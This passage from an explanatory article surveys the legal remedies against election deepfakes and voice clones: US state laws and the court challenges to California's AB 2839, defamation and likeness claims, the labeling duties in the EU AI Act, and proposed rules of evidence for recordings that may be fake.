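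This claim is simpler than most of the others because recipients don't have to prove that the message was false or that it changed their vote, but they do have to find the caller. In New Hampshire, investigators traced the calls through Lingo and two related calling companies to Kramer, because each business knew its customer. The same recording on an anonymous social media account would have left no such trail, and telephone law would not have covered it.

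### State election laws and free speech

Many states have passed laws on deepfakes of candidates, but the laws differ widely in what they cover. A 2019 Texas law made it a crime to create and distribute a deceptive deepfake within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. It applied only to video, so it would not have covered a robocall like Kramer's.

California went further in September 2024 with AB 2839, a law that allowed candidates, election officials and anyone who received deceptive election content to sue for damages and a court order against it. Its ban on such content began 120 days before an election. A claimant had to show that the distributor knew the content was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that the content was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects or undermine confidence in the election. Parody was lawful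 if it carried a label.

Christopher Kohls, who had made a mock campaign advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued as soon as California's governor signed the law. The law required a label as large as the biggest other text in the video, and Kohls said a label that size would fill the whole screen in his. On October 2, 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel." He reasoned that the First Amendment protects even false political speech in many cases, and that California could have relied on narrower remedies and on people answering false speech with true speech.

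California replied that the law covered only deliberate or reckless deception that threatened real harm, and that it let parodists publish if they labeled their work. It also argued that realistic fakes spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. Mendez nevertheless struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment in August 2025. The same month, he ruled against a companion law requiring large platforms to block or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

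The state's argument about speed is strong when voters can't see the correction. Someone who gets a private phone call on Sunday night may not see a reply before voting on Tuesday, but Kohls's video was public, so critics could answer it at once. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law against lying about whether people can vote in November therefore has a better chance in court than one against making a candidate look foolish.

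### Defamation and likeness claims

A candidate can sue over a deepfake under existing defamation law. The claimant must show that the fake made a false factual claim about them, that other people saw it and that it damaged their reputation. Politicians and other public figures must also prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or had serious doubts about it. That may be easy to prove against the person who made the fake but hard against someone who only reposted it. If the publisher is anonymous, the claimant must first identify them. The case will usually outlast the campaign, so a win may restore the candidate's reputation but come too late to affect the election.

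Many states also let people sue over the unauthorized use of their face or voice, mainly in advertising or other trade. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York allowed the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage to pursue such a claim against Lovo, a company they accuse of selling clones of their voices. He dismissed most of their federal claims. These suits work better for performers than for politicians, because performers can show lost work, while people who imitate politicians are often making a political point.

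### The EU's labeling duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places duties on businesses that make or use AI, whether or not anyone has complained. Companies that provide generative systems must mark the output so software can recognize it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for obvious art and satire. National authorities can fine violators up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The authorities must prove that the mark or disclosure was missing, but they don't have to prove that the content deceived anyone.

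The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, so the deadline for older systems depends on whether and how legislators adopted that proposal. Companies such as Anthropic have begun to watermark their output, which is the clearest early result. The disclosure rule does little against a private person who makes a political fake, because it doesn't cover personal, non-professional use.

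### Recordings that may be fake in court

Most of these remedies eventually depend on whether a court considers a recording genuine. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. A witness who knows the speaker's voice can provide that evidence, but even an honest witness may mistake a good voice clone for the speaker.

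Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, proposed a stricter test. The party challenging a recording would first have to show that it was more likely than not fake or altered. The court would then admit the recording only if its value as evidence outweighed the harm it could do to that party. The first step would stop people from demanding a costly inquiry merely by saying "deepfake." But it may be too hard for a defendant who can't afford an expert, and the second step could let a jury hear a recording that is probably fake or altered.

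The committee that drafts the federal rules considered a different version, under which the challenger would need only enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the recording would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. This version is easier for the challenger and keeps the court focused on whether the recording is real. In 2025 the committee held it in reserve instead of proposing it for adoption, partly because courts had seen few disputed deepfakes.

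Judges have handled some cases without a new rule. In 2023, lawyers for Tesla declined to confirm that recorded remarks by Elon Musk about its driver-assistance software were genuine, noting that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. California judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for recorded statements. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about whether he had made the remarks.
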